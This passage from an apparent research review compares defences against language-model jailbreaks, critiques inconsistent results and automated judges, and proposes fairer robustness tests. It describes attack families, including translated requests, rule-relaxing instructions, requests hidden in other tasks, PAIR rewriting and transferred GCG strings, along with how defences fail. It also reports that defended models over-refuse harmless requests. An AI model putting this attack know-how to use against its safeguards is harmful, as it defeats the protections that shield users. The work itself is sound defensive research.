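The choice of harmless training examples may also affect whether the gains hold. The WildJailbreak experiment included harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so the model had to tell them apart. Behrouzi and colleagues used only reasoning questions as harmless examples, so a model could learn to refuse anything that doesn't look like a reasoning question, which would stop almost any jailbreak. Their over-refusal test also used reasoning questions, so it cannot rule this out.

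### Attackers who know about the defence

NeST is meant for models that users can reach only through prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues exclude attackers who can read or change the weights, so their results do not apply to models that anyone can download. The attackers they do consider may know that the developer used NeST and roughly how it works.

The NeST paper reports one simulation of a persistent attacker. An automated tool sent 20,000 prompts to Phi-4, mutating known jailbreaks and using the model's answers as feedback. It succeeded about 156 times (0.78%) before NeST and about 6 times (0.03%) afterwards. But the attack was weak, since the same model had failed on 25.2% of the ordinary WildJailbreak prompts before training. The tool also started from its default prompts and was not designed to exploit anything about NeST.

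Behrouzi and colleagues left out the GCG attack because it needs the model's gradients. An attacker without a closed model's gradients can still find a character string on an open model and try it on the closed one. In a 2025 study of a different defence, transferred strings succeeded 34.9% of the time on average against three undefended models.

### Why do SN-Tune's results conflict?

Zhao and colleagues, who developed SN-Tune, found that it lowered the average attack success rate to between 2.0% and 4.5% in three models. In Behrouzi and colleagues' main test, SN-Tune made seven of the ten models less safe. The two groups did not test any of the same models, and this and several other differences could have contributed to the different results.

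One difference between the two studies is their choice of attacks. A quarter of Zhao and colleagues' harmful score comes from direct requests, which SN-Tune stopped completely. PAIR, which rewrites the request, was the most successful disguised attack after SN-Tune, or tied for it, in all three models. Behrouzi and colleagues' main test used only rewritten requests.

Another is how Behrouzi and colleagues trained SN-Tune. They list the training data and number of epochs or steps for every other method, but not for this one. If they kept the original 50 documents, SN-Tune had far fewer examples than NeST, which had 20,000. If they used all 20,000 for SN-Tune, they departed from the original method, which relies on very light training. Their neuron search may also have differed from the original. Zhao and colleagues trained about 0.5% of the parameters, while Behrouzi and colleagues trained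 0.5–1.3% in nine models and 15.6% in Phi-4-mini.

SN-Tune's measured success also depends on the judge. Zhao and colleagues describe only keyword matching, which could have made SN-Tune look better than it was. But results in the later study also differ between its two judges. SN-Tune lowered the attack success rate only slightly when measured with Qwen3Guard, but to near zero when measured with Llama Guard. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate fell from 40.5% to 35.9% with Qwen3Guard and from 15.1% to 0.1% with Llama Guard. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 69.4% to 67.6% with Qwen3Guard and from 28.7% to 2.4% with Llama Guard.

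*NeuroBreak* reports a third result, for RSN-Tune, the version of SN-Tune that avoids neurons needed for ordinary text. The study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models Zhao and colleagues had used with SN-Tune, on examples of five jailbreak methods and tested it on new examples of the same five. RSN-Tune preserved the model's general ability but was still weak against the more advanced attacks. Because the training included these attack methods, overfitting to known attacks cannot fully explain the weakness.

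Both later studies used the method as a baseline for their own, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method. The later results do not refute the original ones, but they are a good reason not to expect a 2% attack success rate on other models and attacks. Researchers could narrow down the cause of the difference by rescoring the answers from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with several modern judges, then testing the same trained models on WildJailbreak.

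Circuit Breaker's results vary just as much. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it lowered the harmful score to 3.0–10.0% in models that could already follow instructions, but left it at 87.5–92.5% in base models.

In Behrouzi and colleagues' main test, the version of Circuit Breaker with added safety data left all ten models less safe than they were with no training. They conclude that Circuit Breaker mainly suppresses harmful behaviour that appeared in training. This does not explain why adding safety data would more than double the attack success rate, though it might explain a lack of improvement.

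Another possible explanation is that Behrouzi and colleagues combined the data incorrectly. Circuit Breaker disrupts the activations associated with harmful answers and uses a separate set of examples to preserve good behaviour, including refusals. WildJailbreak pairs its harmful prompts with refusals. If these refusals were added to the examples whose activations the method disrupts, training would have weakened refusal. Behrouzi and colleagues do not say which answers accompanied the added prompts, so the 61.9% figure should not count as a fair measure of Circuit Breaker.

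### What a few examples of an attack can teach

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposes accepting that new attacks will get through and learning from them quickly. Its strongest method starts from one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of each example, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. The developer then uses them to fine-tune a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model.

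Averaged over three models, this reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds. The reduction was more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as requests in a different code from the one in the examples. Most of the benefit required the imitations. Across both kinds of test, the average attack success rate was about 12% without them and 1.3% with the full number.

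Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to block the known attacks. After one example of each strategy, these rules cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. But they overfit to the attacks' wording and lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the fine-tuned classifier did.

Each altered attack still used one of the six strategies in the training data, so the experiment does not test a new strategy. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks to evade it. Refusals of ordinary user queries rose only slightly, but the classifier had been trained on queries from the same collection, and the test queries were not chosen to look harmful.

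*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative that needs no further training. The developer keeps a pool of harmful requests with safe answers. For each new prompt, the system finds the most similar examples and shows them to the model before it answers. When someone discovers a new attack, the developer adds examples of it to the pool.

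They compared this with showing the model the same fixed safety examples every time. These are average attack success rates for three models:

| New attack | No defence | Fixed safety examples | Retrieval, with examples of the attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Telling the model to relax its rules | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hiding the request inside another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

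Training on fixed examples stopped most of the translated requests but did little against instructions to relax the rules. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on fixed examples of requests hidden inside another task, and 42.5% of the rule-relaxing attacks still succeeded.

Adding examples of the attack helped, but the comparison also changes how the system chooses its examples. Retrieval can help even without examples of the same attack, because it finds refusals on the same subject. With a pool that started from direct requests, retrieval reduced PAIR's success rate from 33.3% to 15.9%, while fixed examples reduced it to 21.5%. Chen and colleagues do not report how retrieval performed on the three new attacks before they added the matching examples, so it is unclear how much those examples helped. They tested performance on programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but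 not on harmless requests that look dangerous.

By 2026, automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red could shorten the time between finding a weakness and fixing it, but the developer still depends on the attacker to discover new families of attacks.

### How reliable are the judges?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human ratings on two datasets. One contains 400 answers, including refusals. The other contains 330 answers that are not refusals, and people rated 73 of them as successful attacks. The five judges that need a general-purpose language model all used the same one, so differences between them came mainly from their methods.

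JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the answer addresses each, did best on both datasets, matching human judgments on 92.3% of the first and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came next with 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges based on a single overall verdict did worse. JADES's developers created the first dataset, so its result on the second is better evidence of its accuracy.

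A judge can agree with people on most answers and still make large errors about which attacks succeeded. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the second dataset, but only 64.7% of the attacks it labelled successful were. The published scores imply that it flagged about 85 answers, including roughly 55 of the 73 true successes and 30 false alarms. Its labels would give an attack success rate of 26%, close to the 22% that people found, because the false alarms partly offset the successes it missed. These errors may not cancel out when comparing two defences if one tends to produce the kind of answer that the judge mislabels.

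Small differences between well-defended models are especially hard to trust. Suppose 11 of 1,000 answers are truly harmful, and the judge flags all 11 but also wrongly flags 5.8% of the rest, matching JADES's error rate on the first dataset. It would count 68 successful attacks instead of 11. The error would probably be smaller in practice, because well-defended models mostly give plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Even so, a gap like the one between full fine-tuning (1.0%) and NeST (1.1%) is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

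Mu did not test Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard, but points out that safety classifiers like these detect harmful content without establishing whether the answer fulfils the request. The two classifiers give conflicting results for full fine-tuning as well as SN-Tune. In Llama-3.2-1B, full fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 40.5% to 2.1% when measured with Qwen3Guard, but only from 15.1% to 14.8% when measured with Llama Guard.

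Behrouzi and colleagues' main test also shares a weakness with keyword matching. It counts any answer that contains an explicit refusal as safe, however Qwen3Guard classifies the rest. This could favour any method that trains on refusals.

### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would hold out whole families of attacks, grouped by how they work. If template attacks are held out, researchers should not use any of them to find neurons, choose examples, train the model or adjust its settings. They would repeat the process with each family held out in turn. Fomin's work on classifiers offers a useful example. Fomin merged two datasets built on the same password-protection prompts, because holding out only one of them would not have made the test independent.

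The results should list each attack family separately, because an average can hide a large drop. In one of David and Fomin's experiments on Llama, adding a general instruction to read carefully lowered the average AUC by less than half a point, but AUC rose on two datasets and fell from 83 to 63 on another. An attacker would choose the family that works best, so the worst result matters more than the average.

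Attackers should also know the defence and have many attempts. At NeST's average attack success rate of 1.1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders publicly broke several defences, including Circuit Breaker's method, within hours of release. Testing with a fixed set of old jailbreaks cannot reproduce such attacks.

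Several judges should score the same answers, including at least one that checks whether the answer fulfils the request. People should check a sample, especially where the judges disagree.

Finally, every family of attacks needs harmless counterparts with the same disguise, such as a role-play prompt that asks for a cake recipe. These reveal over-refusal like that in *NeuroBreak*, where one round of neuron-guided training improved resistance to all five attack methods, but the model then rejected many more harmless requests. Comparisons are most informative when the methods lead to refusal of about the same share of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues could adjust their classifier's threshold to keep refusals at the original level. A fine-tuned model has no such threshold, but researchers can train several versions with different shares of harmless examples and compare those with similar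 over-refusal. WildJailbreak already contains harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, so researchers could start by running them on the models trained with NeST, LoRA and full fine-tuning.
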